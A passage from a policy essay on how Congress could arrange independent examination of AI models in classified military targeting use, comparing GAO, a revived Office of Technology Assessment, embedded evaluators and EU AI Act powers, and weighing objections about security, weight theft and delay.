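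The developer's own specialists would know the model best, and some of Anthropic's staff have Top Secret clearances, but they have an obvious interest in the result. A developer might also hesitate to tell a committee that its model is unsuitable for a military task. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials warned that any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could now lead to a supply-chain designation. If they are right, a developer might fear the same response to such an admission.

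No single candidate is sufficient, but several could work together. GAO could lead the examination and report to Congress, while specialists from a research center run the experiments on the Pentagon's network. The developer would answer questions about the model without controlling the report. The contractor directive of November 2026 would complicate this, since the developer would have to notify the White House of the request.

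### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own experts for questions like this. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment to study technical subjects for its committees, under a board split equally between the two parties. By the early 1990s the office had about 140 permanent staff and cost around $22 million a year.

*SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, examined President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The shield's software would have had to work the first time it was used in a war, because nobody could test it in those conditions beforehand. The office judged that it had a significant probability of failing catastrophically. The Pentagon's classification review delayed the public version, and much of the analysis of how an enemy might attack the shield stayed secret. But members of Congress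 could read the classified report, and the analysts who wrote it worked for Congress.

The new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 to save money, and GAO has since taken over some of its work. Reviving the office wouldn't by itself give Congress access to model weights or classified images, but it would give committees staff who could help write a request for an examination and tell a good examination from a bad one.

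### Deeper access outside the military

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Of the two companies, only OpenAI is among the suppliers Palantir named after Maven stopped using Claude.

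An evaluator embedded at a developer could, in principle, see weights, training data and internal test results that no congressional body has seen, but no more than the developer itself can see. An evaluator at Anthropic would not have seen any prompts or outputs from the Pentagon's network. An evaluator with the right clearance might still examine a government model before delivery, if the company and the Pentagon agreed.

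The White House accord of September 29 covers more of Maven's suppliers. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed it, along with Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police." Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Palantir didn't sign, so the accord doesn't cover the software that combines the models with maps and intelligence. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures without learning anything about a particular strike.

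Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate serious risks, a power Congress has given no American agency. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention model weights, but "further appropriate technical means and tools" could plausibly include them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to punish a refusal with a fine of up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

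The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The European Commission could examine the commercial version of a model on the European market, but its findings might not apply to the version in Maven. For example, Anthropic says it trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial model may refuse to process.

None of these three arrangements is publicly known to cover a model in classified military use, but they show that some developers will accept deeper scrutiny and that a government can require it by law.

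### Objections to an internal examination

An examination's findings could help an enemy. If examiners report that a detector relies on trucks to recognize a barracks, an army can hide its barracks by parking the trucks elsewhere, or draw fire onto a school by parking them there. This risk is a stronger reason for secrecy than the general wish to protect military software. But it is also a reason to look for such flaws, since an enemy may discover them by watching which buildings the military strikes. The examiners could give the details to cleared members and publish only the error rate, at least until engineers have retrained the detector.

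Each additional person with access to the weights also adds some risk that they will be stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways attackers might steal weights, including bribing or threatening employees. A thief could use a detector's weights to design camouflage that fools it. Examiners can keep the added risk small by working where the weights already are and leaving with only their results. They would need a second running copy of the model, because nobody should alter activations in a system that is proposing real targets, but that copy could stay on the same network. Open-weight language models have no secret weights to steal unless the Pentagon has retrained them.

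An examination could also delay the adoption of a better model, because building the tools for it may take longer than the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models. Approval therefore shouldn't always wait for an internal examination. Examiners could instead study a model already in service, using a random sample of its past recommendations, and the military could keep using the model unless they found something serious. Tools for examining a detector that stays in service for years would be worth building, even if tools for a language model soon became obsolete.

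The objection that few members could judge the findings is harder to answer. Even specialists disagree about what a pattern of activations represents, and a confident expert could mislead a committee as easily as a heat map could. Congress could require results that people can check, such as "removing the model's representation of trucks eliminated 100 of 1,000 marks, and random changes of the same size eliminated four." A second team could then repeat the experiment on the same saved cases. Members wouldn't have to understand how the probe works, but they would need someone on their own staff who does, especially if the two teams got different answers.
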